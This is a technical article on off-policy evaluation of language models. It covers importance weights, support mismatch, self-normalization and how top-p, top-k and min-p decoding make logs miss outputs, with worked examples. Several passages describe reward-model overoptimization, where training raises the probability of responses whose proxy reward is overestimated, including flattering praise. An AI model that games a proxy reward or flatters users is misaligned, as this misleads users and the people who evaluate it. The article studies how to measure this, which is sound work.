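# Support mismatch between reference and optimized language-model policies as a limit on off-policy correction

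## Using logged outputs to judge a policy that did not write them

Off-policy evaluation is the statistical problem of estimating how well one decision rule would perform from records that a different rule produced. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. In a standard example, a website owner uses a log of the ads shown and the clicks they received to estimate how another way of choosing ads would have done. A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt and answers by drawing one according to those probabilities.

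The usual method is importance weighting, which weights each logged output by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The method needs overlap, meaning that the old policy could have produced any output the new one can. Without overlap, the two policies have a support mismatch.

With language models, the problem arises from the way developers train them on human preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the sequence. People compare pairs of responses from a first model, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. As training continues, the score keeps rising, while human-judged quality levels off or falls. The reward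 model learned from text that the trained model no longer writes. Fresh human judgments are expensive, so *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) examines whether feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another.

### The log and the two unknowns

Suppose a laboratory has a log of n entries. Each entry records a prompt x, a response y, the probability with which the system drew that response, a proxy reward r and a true outcome u. The proxy reward is the score that training will increase, usually a reward model's, and the true outcome is what that score stands in for, such as a human rating. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) sets up the general problem the same way, with contexts, actions, rewards and action probabilities. The laboratory then trains a new policy against r and wants to use the log to judge it.

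The first quantity is the mean true outcome u over the new policy's responses. The second is the gap, the average amount by which the proxy overstates the outcome on those responses. Proxy and outcome are usually on different scales, so comparing them requires a calibration function f, fitted on labeled entries in the log, that predicts the outcome from the proxy reward r. The gap is then the mean of f(r) − u over the new policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use the same quantity with the sign reversed and show that a calibrated proxy gives the right average for a policy exactly when this quantity is zero.

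In practice, outcome labels are scarce. Landesberg and Narayan start from a log in which an automatic judge has scored every response, but only a small random sample has an expensive label. The new policy's mean proxy reward is easy to estimate by sampling responses and running the reward model on them, so the labels are the part of the log one hopes to reuse.

A case with one prompt and four possible responses is small enough to check by hand.

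| Response | Logging probability | Optimized probability | Importance weight | Proxy reward | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |

Over a long log, the plain averages are 2.0 for the proxy and 0.40 for the outcome, while the optimized policy's means are 3.0 and 0.45. They differ because the plain averages describe the policy that wrote the log, and A makes up two fifths of that log but only a tenth of what the optimized policy writes.

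Errors in the estimated gap between predicted and true outcomes are harder to notice. A least-squares line fitted to the log predicts an outcome of 0.16 + 0.12r. Its errors average to zero on the log, so the proxy looks well calibrated. For the optimized policy, the line predicts 0.52 but the true outcome is 0.45, a gap of 0.07. Nearly all of that gap comes from D, where the line predicts 0.64 and the true outcome is 0.3. D is rare in the log, so it has little effect on the fitted line, but optimization has made it the most common response.

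A more flexible curve would close the gap in this example because each score belongs to a single response. With real scores, Landesberg and Narayan point out, a policy given the same prompts may produce a different kind of response (longer or more flattering, for example), so the same score can correspond to a different outcome. They tested this on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 in place of the expensive grader. A calibration fitted on the base policy's responses held for three other policies but failed for a fourth, an adversarial "unhelpful" policy whose outcomes were on average 0.31 lower than predicted. They chose that policy to break the calibration, so the result is evidence that a calibration can fail to carry over, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary optimization makes it fail.

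### The reference, logging and optimized policies

The reference policy is the language model that optimization starts from, with its full next-token probabilities. The logging policy is the distribution that produced the logged outputs. It depends on both the model and its decoding settings, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each token is sampled. The optimized policy is the model after training or selection for a higher proxy reward.

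The reference policy and the logging policy are easy to conflate, often harmlessly. Ackermann and colleagues treat them as one when they note that their reweighting requires every response the optimized policy can produce to be possible under the starting model. They add that every language model with a softmax output (the last step of the network, which turns scores into probabilities) meets this condition, because a softmax gives every token some probability. This is true of the reference policy, but whether it is true of the logging policy depends on the decoding settings. Temperature sampling keeps every probability above zero, but top-p sampling sets some to zero by discarding improbable tokens before each draw.

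The denominator can be wrong even when the decoding settings are the same. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training from old samples, counts a different inference engine (the software that runs the model to generate text) as a different logging policy. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues record each token's probability when they sample it, because the training software may later assign the same token a slightly different probability. Small discrepancies add up, and Landesberg and Narayan found large errors even for a clone of their logging policy. Every weight should have been 1, but the weights they computed varied so much that the log was worth only 26 percent of its nominal size.

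### The importance-weighting identity

Write μ(y) for the logging policy's probability of response y to a fixed prompt, and π(y) for the optimized policy's. Then:

(1) mean of u under π = Σ π(y) · u(y)

(2) = Σ μ(y) · (π(y) / μ(y)) · u(y)

(3) = mean of w(y) · u(y) under μ, where w(y) = π(y) / μ(y)

Line 1 is the definition of a mean. Line 3 is a mean over the logging policy, which we can estimate from the log. Line 2 multiplies and divides by μ(y), so it requires overlap, meaning that μ(y) must be above zero wherever π(y) is. If μ(y) is zero for a response that the optimized policy can write, that response's term drops out of the sum, and nothing in the log can replace it. The optimized policy doesn't need to cover every response the logging policy can write, because the responses it cannot write get weight zero.

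The ratio w(y) is the importance weight. In the example, the weighted outcomes are 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 for A and 0.3 × 0.67 × 0.5, 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.7 and 0.1 × 4 × 0.3 for the other outputs, which add up to 0.45. The same weights change the proxy mean from the logged 2.0 to 3.0, and the fitted line's average error from zero to 0.07, which is the true gap. The derivation holds for any u, so the same weights work for any quantity that the log records.

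Two assumptions are implicit in the algebra. The prompts must follow the same distribution for both policies, and a given response must have the same expected outcome whichever policy wrote it. The second assumption is plausible if raters see only the text, but it would fail if, for example, they had become stricter by the time the new model came out.

Ackermann and colleagues apply the identity to training the reward model, reweighting its loss so that the old comparisons count as they would if the current policy had written the responses. Each comparison involves two responses, so its weight is the product of two ratios. For example, a comparison of C with D would have a weight of 1.5 × 4 = 6.

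### Support, overlap and KL divergence

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives probability above zero. Overlap, which statisticians also call positivity and Sachdeva and colleagues call full support, means that the support of π lies inside the support of μ. Under this condition, the average of the weighted outcomes is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many hypothetical logs.

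Strict overlap is a stronger condition that requires one constant to bound every weight. The term comes from medical and social studies, where overlap means that each kind of person had some chance of getting each treatment. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) defines strict overlap as a probability of treatment that stays a fixed distance from both 0 and 1, and shows that this amounts to bounding a likelihood ratio from above and below. Reweighting toward an optimized policy needs only the upper bound. As D'Amour and colleagues explain, ordinary overlap is enough to make the target a function of the data, but the usual guarantees about how fast the error shrinks with more data require strict overlap, unless one makes assumptions about the outcomes.

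The distinction between overlap and bounded weights hardly matters in the example with four responses, where the largest weight is 4. A language model with a maximum length also has finitely many possible responses to a given prompt, so overlap guarantees that some constant bounds the weights. But that constant can be so large that the bound is useless.

KL divergence measures how far the optimized policy is from the logging policy on average. It is the mean of log w(y) over the optimized policy's responses, which in the example is 0.46 nats using natural logarithms. It never exceeds the logarithm of the largest weight, here 1.39, and it is infinite when overlap fails. Developers who train against a reward model commonly subtract a multiple of a KL divergence from the reward, but they measure that divergence from the reference policy rather than the logging policy.

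### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The plain estimator is the average of wu over the n logged entries. It is unbiased under overlap but can still give impossible values on a finite log. Suppose ten logged draws contain A three times, B three times, C twice and D twice, which is one more D than expected. The plain estimate of the mean proxy reward is then 4.58, which is higher than any response's score.

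Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, trace this kind of anomaly to the sum of the weights. Under overlap the weights average 1 in expectation, and on a particular log they may not; in these ten draws they average 1.375. The self-normalized estimator divides by what the weights actually add up to:

estimate = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of observed values, so it always stays within their range, and adding a constant to every outcome shifts it by the same amount. The plain estimator has neither property. On the ten draws, self-normalization gives 3.33 for the proxy (true value 3.0) and 0.41 for the outcome (true value 0.45), while the plain estimate of the outcome is 0.57. Self-normalization introduces a bias, which vanishes as the log grows if there is overlap.

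With a large log, subtracting a constant baseline from every outcome, averaging the weighted remainders and adding the baseline back can do better than self-normalization. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, when the weights are bounded, the best such baseline does at least as well as self-normalization in the limit. For the four responses, their formulas give a variance, multiplied by n, of 0.196 for the plain estimator of the outcome, 0.066 for the self-normalized one and 0.053 with the best baseline, so self-normalizing already achieves most of the improvement. Estimating the baseline from the same log introduces a small bias, of the same order as that of self-normalization.

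The average weight is also a check on the denominators. Suppose the software sampled the log at temperature 0.5, but an analyst divided by the untempered probabilities in the table. If each response is treated as a single token, temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the log would contain the responses in proportions of about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The weights would then average 0.67 instead of 1, which reveals the mistake, and the plain estimate of the outcome would converge to 0.31. Self-normalizing does not correct the error. It gives an outcome estimate of 0.46, which is close to the true value by luck, and a proxy estimate of 2.5, when the true value is 3.0.

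### Whole responses and single tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The probability of a response is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The logging policy's probability factors in the same way, so the whole-response weight is the product of one ratio per token. Even ratios close to 1 can multiply into a very large weight. If each of 500 tokens is 5 percent more probable under the optimized policy, the response has a weight of about 39 billion. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so it is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, a result D'Amour and colleagues cite as the chain rule.

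Many training methods weight each token by its own ratio alone instead of using the product of the token ratios. Suppose the four responses are each two tokens long, with A and B sharing one first token and C and D sharing another. The logging policy chooses the C–D first token 30 percent of the time, and the optimized policy chooses it 70 percent of the time. If we weight each logged response only by the ratio for its second token, the estimates converge to 2.24 for the proxy and 0.42 for the outcome, while the optimized policy's means are 3.0 and 0.45. These estimates are the means for a hybrid policy in which the logging policy chooses the first token and the optimized policy chooses the second. The first token accounts for 0.34 of the 0.46 nats of KL divergence between the two policies, and the single-token weight ignores that part.

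Hu and colleagues note that a token weight corrects the choice of the next token but not the distribution of the preceding text, which still follows the logging policy. They still use token weights for training because the product of the weights over a full output is so variable, and they derive an upper bound on the error that grows with the square of the total drift across positions. At a constant drift per token, doubling the length quadruples the bound. That may be tolerable when the logging policy is a few updates old, but a policy at the end of a long optimization run can have drifted much further.

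Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, make an intermediate choice by multiplying the ratios only up to the token whose contribution to the training signal they are correcting. The later ratios average 1 under the logging policy, so dropping them removes noise without introducing bias. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes dropping later ratios in evaluation too when rewards arrive along the way, because a reward at one step cannot depend on later choices. But a human rating of a finished response arrives after the last token, so the product must include every ratio.

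## Outputs the logging policy can never produce

Suppose overlap fails because the logging policy in the four-response example never writes D, while the optimized policy, the proxy rewards and the true outcomes stay the same. The next section explains how ordinary decoding settings give responses like D a probability of exactly zero.

| Response | Logging probability | Optimized probability | Importance weight | Proxy reward | True outcome |
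|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | undefined | 4 | 0.3 |

The uncovered mass is the share of the optimized policy's outputs that the logging policy could never produce. Here it is 0.4, all from D, so the covered mass is 0.6.

### The omitted term

Only covered responses can enter the log, so the weighted average converges to a sum over those alone:

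mean of w(y) · u(y) under μ = Σ over covered y of μ(y) · (π(y) / μ(y)) · u(y)

= Σ over covered y of π(y) · u(y)

= (mean of u under π) − Σ over uncovered y of π(y) · u(y)

The last sum is the error. In the example, A, B and C contribute 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.33, but the true mean is 0.45. The missing 0.12 is D's probability times its outcome, 0.4 × 0.3.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove this for contexts and actions in general, and *RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models partly on text from other sources, proves it for whole generated sequences. In its lemma, *RL-PLUS* also states that the error is zero only when overlap holds. Strictly, the error is also zero if the uncovered outcomes average zero, which cannot happen if every outcome is positive.

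The omitted term does not depend on the size of the log. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, split the expected squared error into a variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of entries, and a squared bias, which does not shrink as entries are added. With 100 entries, a 95 percent confidence interval around the plain estimate would typically run from about 0.27 to 0.39. With 10,000 entries, it would run from about 0.324 to 0.336, a narrower interval around a wrong value. Douglas and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the log contains only actions that the new policy would never take. Every weight is then zero, so the estimate is exactly zero with no variance.

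They also show that leaving some actions out of a small log can reduce the total error, because actions with tiny logging probabilities produce very large weights. This is a reason to accept a known bias when designing a log, but it doesn't help someone interpret a log with unknown omissions.

### What self-normalization estimates instead

The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so in the example it converges to 0.33 / 0.6 = 0.55, the mean outcome over the covered responses. Without overlap, its bias approaches a fixed value as the log grows instead of vanishing.

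Write q for the uncovered mass, c for the optimized policy's mean outcome on covered responses and m for its mean outcome on uncovered ones. Then:

true mean = (1 − q) · c + q · m

error of the plain estimator = −q · m = −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12

error of the self-normalized estimator = q · (c − m) = 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.3) = +0.10

The errors have opposite signs because plain weighting in effect assigns D an outcome of 0, which is too low, while self-normalization assigns it the covered average of 0.55, which is too high. This happens whenever the uncovered outputs are worse than the covered ones but better than zero. For the proxy reward, both estimates are too low because D scores higher than anything in the log. The plain estimate of the mean proxy is 1.4 and the self-normalized estimate is 2.33, while the true value is 3.0.

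Subtracting a baseline b before weighting and adding it back afterwards is harmless under overlap, but here it assigns D the outcome b. The estimate becomes 0.33 + 0.4b, so it depends on the analyst's choice of b. For this reason, *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) advises against such corrections when overlap fails. Without a baseline, the estimate still depends on where the outcome scale puts its zero. If a laboratory recorded the same ratings on a scale from −1 to 0, the plain estimate would correspond to 0.73 on the original scale instead of 0.33.

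With one prompt, the self-normalized estimate is the value of a restricted policy that behaves like the optimized one but never writes D. With several prompts, the estimate can differ from that value. Suppose two prompts are equally common. The first has full coverage and a mean outcome of 0.8, while the second has a covered mass of 0.1 and a covered mean of 0.2. The restricted policy would average 0.5 over the two prompts. Self-normalizing over the whole log gives (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 1.1, or about 0.75, because the second prompt gets a tenth of the weight of the first.

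### Which outputs end up uncovered

If the uncovered outputs were a random sample of what the optimized policy writes, c and m would be about equal and self-normalization would be nearly right. One reason to expect otherwise, from Sachdeva and colleagues, is that operators tend to exclude actions they expect to do badly, to spare users from them. The uncovered actions therefore include a disproportionate share of bad ones.

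Optimization raises the probability of responses with high proxy rewards, whether the reward is high because the response is good or because the reward model has made a mistake. For responses like those in the log, human labels can expose the mistake and a developer can correct it. But the log has no labels for responses the logging policy never wrote, so training can keep raising the probability of a response whose reward is overestimated. Training may also find good responses that the old policy never gave, but the uncovered outputs will probably include high-scoring ones whose quality nobody has checked.

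The damage is greatest when the log is used to test whether the proxy still predicts the outcome. A least-squares line fitted to the new log predicts an outcome of about −0.04 + 0.254r. It fits A, B and C to within about 0.03, but for D it predicts 0.98 when the true outcome is 0.3. Under the optimized policy, the true gap between predicted and actual outcomes is 0.27, but the reweighted log gives a gap of 0.002 with plain weights and 0.003 after self-normalization. Reweighting works correctly on the covered responses, but the line has very little error on them.

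### The average weight as a check

Setting u to 1 for every response in the derivation above shows what the average weight converges to:

mean of w(y) under μ = Σ over covered y of π(y) = 1 − q

The expected weight equals the covered mass, so one minus the average weight estimates the uncovered mass. In the example, the expected weight is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.57 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.6. Sachdeva and colleagues note that this calculation requires the probability recorded with each logged action but no further access to the logging policy. For a language model, the analyst also needs the optimized policy's probability for each logged response.

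The recorded probabilities must be the ones that generated the log. In the previous section, a mistake about temperature produced an average weight of 0.67 even though overlap was complete. An analyst who trusted the recorded probabilities would wrongly conclude that a third of the optimized policy's outputs were uncovered. Errors in the other direction can raise the average toward 1 and hide a real gap.

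The log must also be large enough for rare responses to appear, because the check cannot distinguish impossible outputs from those that have not appeared yet. Suppose the logging policy wrote D once in 10,000 responses. D's weight would be 4,000 and the expected weight would be 1, but a log of 1,000 entries would miss D about 90 percent of the time, and the average weight would then be near 0.6.

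Sachdeva and colleagues give a guarantee in which the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the smallest nonzero logging probability. In the example, where that probability is 0.25, the guarantee requires about 12,000 entries to estimate the covered mass to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, although the actual spread of the weights implies that about 200 would be enough. If the smallest probability were one in a million, the guarantee would require more than 700 trillion entries. A particular response of several hundred tokens usually has a far lower probability than one in a million. For whole responses, an average weight well below 1 is therefore a warning sign, but an analyst can rarely use it to estimate the uncovered mass with a guarantee.

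### Worst-case bounds

If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the omitted term lies between 0 and the uncovered mass, so the true mean lies between 0.33 and 0.33 + 0.4 = 0.73. In general, the interval's width is the uncovered mass times the length of the outcome scale.

Without further assumptions, no estimator can narrow the interval. The true mean would be 0.33 if D's outcome were 0 and 0.73 if it were 1, but the logs would look the same in both cases. A narrower interval requires an assumption that connects D to the logged responses, such as smoothness, which a later section discusses.

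The logging policy's mean outcome of 0.43 lies inside the interval, so the log is not enough to determine whether optimization helped or hurt.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) applies bounds of this kind to ad placement on Bing. It sets weights above a chosen limit to zero, so that poorly covered cases count as missing too, and then estimates the missing mass as one minus the average weight. It separately reports the uncertainty from the limited sample, which shrinks with more data from the same system, and the uncertainty from missing exploration, which can be reduced only by collecting data differently.

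The engineers randomized a threshold that controls which ads appear prominently and logged 22 million result pages over five weeks. Estimates for thresholds about 18 percent lower closely matched the results measured on a second group of pages. The uncertainty from missing exploration grew sharply for thresholds outside the randomized range, despite the millions of logged pages.

### What sampling the optimized policy adds

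In many off-policy problems, the reward comes from a user or a patient and is observed only for the action taken. A reward model, by contrast, can score any response sampled from the optimized policy, including those the logging policy could never have produced.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* calls this kind of calculation replay and states that it requires knowing every function on the path from the change to the measurement. The laboratory can replay the proxy reward because it can run both the optimized policy, which responds to the prompt, and the reward model, which scores the response. Replay doesn't work for the true outcome because the last step is a human judgment, which no one can compute.

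Comparing the reweighted mean proxy reward with the mean from direct sampling provides a second check on overlap. Direct sampling gives 3.0 and the plain reweighted estimate is 1.4, so the uncovered responses contribute the remaining 1.6. Dividing this by their mass of 0.4 gives their average proxy reward, 4. Agreement between the self-normalized and direct means is weaker evidence about overlap, because the two would also agree if the uncovered responses had ordinary scores.

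Only the true outcome of D remains unidentified. The fitted line predicts a mean outcome of 0.72 for the optimized policy, and the true mean is bounded between 0.33 and 0.73, so the predicted mean minus the true mean is between −0.01 and 0.39. The log is therefore compatible with either a nearly perfect proxy or a badly wrong one. But sampling has also produced the text of D, so a human could rate it, which would identify its true outcome. A larger log could not.

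### Learning translation from deterministic logs

Overlap fails almost completely when the logging system always gives its single most probable output. Commercial translation services usually did this to avoid showing users inferior translations. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) examined whether such a log could still be used to improve a translation system.

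The experiments used statistical translation systems, which score translations with a weighted sum of features. One system, trained mainly on European Parliament proceedings and web text, translated 122,000 German sentences from TED talks. Another translated 30,000 sentences from French news. The log kept one translation per sentence. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, served as simulated user feedback. Each logged output had a logging probability of 1, so dividing by that probability would have changed nothing. The simplest training objective was the average of each translation's reward multiplied by its probability under the new model.

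Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that a model can maximize that objective by giving every logged translation with a positive reward a probability of 1, however poor the translation. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities removes this incentive, but a model can then do best by keeping probability on only the top-scoring logged translations. Nothing determines where the probability taken from the other logged translations goes, and it may go to unlogged ones that are worse. Both papers address this by adding a regression model that predicts a reward for every candidate translation, logged or not.

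On the TED test set, the original system scored 22.76 BLEU. Training with the divided objective added 0.67 points, and the best method with predicted rewards added 2.02. A system tuned on the reference translations reached 25.58. On news, the best gain was 1.13 points. When Lawrence and colleagues repeated the TED experiment with randomly sampled translations in the log, the best gain was 2.09, only slightly more than the 2.02 without randomization. They concluded that deterministic logging is acceptable in practice.

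Their explanation is that variation across inputs provides some of the exploration. The system translates the same word or phrase differently depending on the rest of the sentence, so the log contains alternative translations of the phrase even though it has only one translation of each sentence. A model whose features are shared across sentences can learn from those alternatives. BLEU probably helps, because it rewards matching phrases, so evidence about a phrase can carry over to new sentences. A human judgment of whether a long answer is honest or useful may not break down into parts in this way.

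Learning a better system from a log is also easier than evaluating one accurately. The researchers could confirm their gains because they had reference translations for a test set. To estimate a new system's BLEU score from a log, they used 10,000 randomly sampled translations, not the deterministic log. Even so, five of their six average errors were 4 points or more, about twice the best gain from learning. On TED, the regression model's average prediction was within 0.67 points of the average reward, but its typical error on a single sentence was 15 points.

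Overlap has to hold for each prompt separately, and variation across inputs does not guarantee this in general. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) gives an example with two equally common inputs, 0 and 1, and two actions with the same names. The logging policy always chooses the action that matches the input, and the new policy always chooses the other one. Each action makes up half the log, but never appears with the input for which the new policy would choose it. The log would be the same whether the unlogged combinations all had reward 0 or all had reward 1, so the new policy's value could be either 0 or 1.

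Langford and colleagues prove that a deterministic log is enough if the choice of action does not depend on the current input and each action appears often enough. A company that rotates among several systems on a fixed schedule can meet this condition by treating the choice of system as the action. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) extends learning to logs without recorded randomization. However, Lawrence and colleagues rejected using changes over time as a source of exploration because commercial translation systems changed too rarely.

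A more recent method, from *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023), compares similar inputs on either side of the point where a deterministic policy switches from one action to another. It assumes that average rewards change continuously with the input. To evaluate an arbitrary new policy, it also assumes that the difference in average reward between any two actions is the same for every input. If this second assumption fails and the log is deterministic, the comparison is valid only for inputs near the switch, which may be enough to evaluate a small change of policy. The method also needs every action to appear somewhere in the log. An optimized language model may adopt a kind of response that the logging policy never gave to any prompt, which leaves no switch to compare across.

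## How top-p sampling removes outputs from the log

Ackermann and colleagues derive a guarantee of overlap from the softmax, but it holds only if the inference engine samples from the network's full probabilities. Common decoding settings, including top-p, discard improbable tokens before sampling. For this reason, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) switched top-p off in *Stale but Stable*, where they trained a model on text from its slightly older versions.

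### Top-p at one position

Suppose a user asks for comments on an essay, and the response so far reads "Your essay is". To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only six next words are possible, each a single token.

| Next word | Reference probability | Logging probability (top-p 0.9) | Optimized probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.526 | 0.24 |
| clear | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.17 |
| short | 0.12 | 0.126 | 0.05 |
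| weak | 0.08 | 0.084 | 0.03 |
| brilliant | 0.04 | 0 | 0.50 |
| derivative | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, sorts the words from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches or exceeds p. The running totals here are 0.50, 0.75, 0.87 and 0.95, so with p = 0.9 the sampler keeps four words and drops "brilliant" and "derivative". It then divides the four remaining probabilities by their total, 0.95, so that they add up to 1, and draws one word.

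The correct logging probability of a token is therefore:

μ(token) = model probability / kept mass, if the sampler kept the token

μ(token) = 0, if it did not

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, use the same expression for truncated samplers in general. For a whole response, the token probabilities multiply, and so do the kept masses:

μ(y) = reference probability of y / (K₁ · K₂ · … · K_T)

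Here K₁ is the kept mass at the first position, K₂ at the second, and so on. The formula applies only if every token was in the allowed set at its position. If any token was outside the set, the whole response has probability zero.

In the last column, training against a reward model that favors praise has raised the probability of "brilliant" from 0.04 to 0.50. No logged response continues with "brilliant", so the log does not cover 0.51 of the optimized policy's probability at this position.

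Statistics computed from the log will understate the change. Yang and colleagues prove that, under overlap, half the average distance of the weights from 1 equals the total variation distance between two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For the six words, this calculation gives 0.255 from the log, while the true distance is 0.51, because the log shows the probability lost by the four kept words but not where it went.

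### Top-k, min-p, greedy decoding and temperature

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2, it keeps only "good" and "clear", so the kept mass is 0.75 and their logging probabilities are 0.667 and 0.333. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.10, which also removes "weak" and leaves a kept mass of 0.87. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, like top-k with k = 1, so "good" has a logging probability of 1. The same formula covers all these methods, since each keeps the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities.

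Top-p, top-k and min-p sampling differ in how much probability they can remove at one position. Top-p never removes more than 1 − p. Top-k has no such limit, because when probability is spread over many tokens, the top 20 may hold only a small share of it. Min-p can also remove a lot. If one token has probability 0.2 and 800 others have 0.001 each, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps only the first token and removes 0.8 of the probability.

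Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales. In exact arithmetic, every positive probability stays positive, so temperature alone preserves full support. At a temperature of 0.5, "derivative" falls from 0.01 to 0.0003, but the log can still contain it. At a temperature of 0.1, a token 100,000 times less probable than the most probable token becomes 10⁵⁰ times less probable, and its probability rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The inference engine vLLM also switches to greedy decoding at temperatures below 0.00001.

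Temperature matters more when combined with truncation. vLLM applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. The tokens that top-p and min-p keep therefore depend on the temperature, as Dia (2026) points out in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*. With p = 0.9, the sampler in the example keeps four words at temperature 1, two at temperature 0.5 and five at temperature 2. The formula for μ must then use the model probability after temperature is applied.

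Dia's own sampler avoids this dependence by choosing the allowed tokens from the network's scores before applying temperature. For each prompt, it also selects one of ten cutoff settings or no truncation, using estimates it updates as it runs. Because it always has some chance of choosing no truncation, overlap holds for the mixture as a whole. To compute a weight, however, an analyst would need the probability of each option at the time, which cannot be determined from the model's name and temperature.

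Logs can also be truncated without anyone choosing it. Wang and colleagues examined 19 programs for training language models with reinforcement learning and found that most sample without truncation by default, but ROLL defaults to top-p 0.7 with top-k 50. Megatron-LM's reinforcement learning code leaves top-k unset, and the engine appears to take the value from the model's configuration file, which is 20 for Qwen3 models. Logs from evaluations are more likely to be truncated than logs from training, because the settings developers commonly recommend for open models, such as top-p 0.95 with top-k 20, are meant for evaluation.

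### How exclusions compound over a response

If a policy has the same probability e of choosing a token outside the allowed set at each position, a response of T tokens contains only allowed tokens with probability (1 − e)ᵀ.

| Chance per token of leaving the allowed set | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |

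The last row is realistic for the untruncated reference policy, since Wang and colleagues measured an average kept mass of about 0.99 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. At that rate, the truncated policy could not produce more than 99 percent of the 500-token responses sampled from the untruncated one. This mismatch would exist even if training left the model unchanged.

Top-p sampling excludes at most 1 − p of the probability mass at each position, but this bound guarantees little about long responses. With p = 0.95 and 500-token responses, it ensures only that the responses top-p can still sample have at least 0.95⁵⁰⁰ of the original probability mass, about one part in 140 billion.

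The constant rate is a simplification that matters little if the rate varies within a response, but a great deal if it varies between prompts. If 400 of 500 positions exclude nothing and the other 100 exclude 0.05 each, the average is still 0.01, and the covered probability is 0.006 instead of 0.007. If half the prompts have a rate of 0.001 and the other half 0.019, the average is again 0.01, but the covered probability at 500 tokens is 0.61 for the first half and 0.00007 for the second, or 0.30 overall. Almost all the coverage then comes from prompts with predictable answers, and the log provides almost no information about the rest.

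The covered mass, the share of the reference policy's probability that the log covers, also has an exact formula that needs no assumption about rates. The reference policy's importance weight for a response in the truncated log is the product of the kept masses, K₁ · K₂ · … · K_T. The expected weight equals the covered mass, so averaging this product over the log estimates it. Rare responses with high products can still make the estimate noisy.

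An uncovered response may be almost identical to a covered one. If the reference policy generates 500 ordinary tokens and one unusual adjective, a human would probably rate the response about the same if a more common word replaced the adjective. The uncovered mass can therefore be close to 1 even when the true outcomes are similar with and without truncation. But reweighting cannot confirm this assumed similarity.

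The assumption that truncation harmlessly removes odd words may also fail for long outputs. Dia argues that small changes in the allowed tokens can send a long chain of reasoning in a different direction. On a reasoning model with 33 billion parameters, training with Dia's sampler instead of untruncated sampling improved average benchmark scores by 1.9 percentage points when responses could run to about 8,000 tokens and by 5.2 points at 32,000. The model's competitive programming rating was 59 points lower at the shorter limit but 212 points higher at the longer one. These comparisons combine the effect of truncation on each output with its effect on what the model learned, so they cannot show how good the excluded outputs were, but they do suggest that truncation is not always harmless.

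### When the optimized policy is truncated too

A laboratory that deploys the optimized policy will usually truncate it as well, and may want to evaluate it that way. Truncating both policies with the same settings can improve overlap, because overlap then fails only where training moves a token across the cutoff.

In the example, applying top-p sampling with p = 0.9 to the optimized probabilities keeps "brilliant", "good" and "clear", which have a total probability of 0.91. Rescaling raises the probability of "brilliant", which the log does not cover, to 0.549. The uncovered mass at this position rises from 0.51 to 0.55 because truncation removes improbable words that the log covers, and rescaling gives part of their probability to "brilliant".

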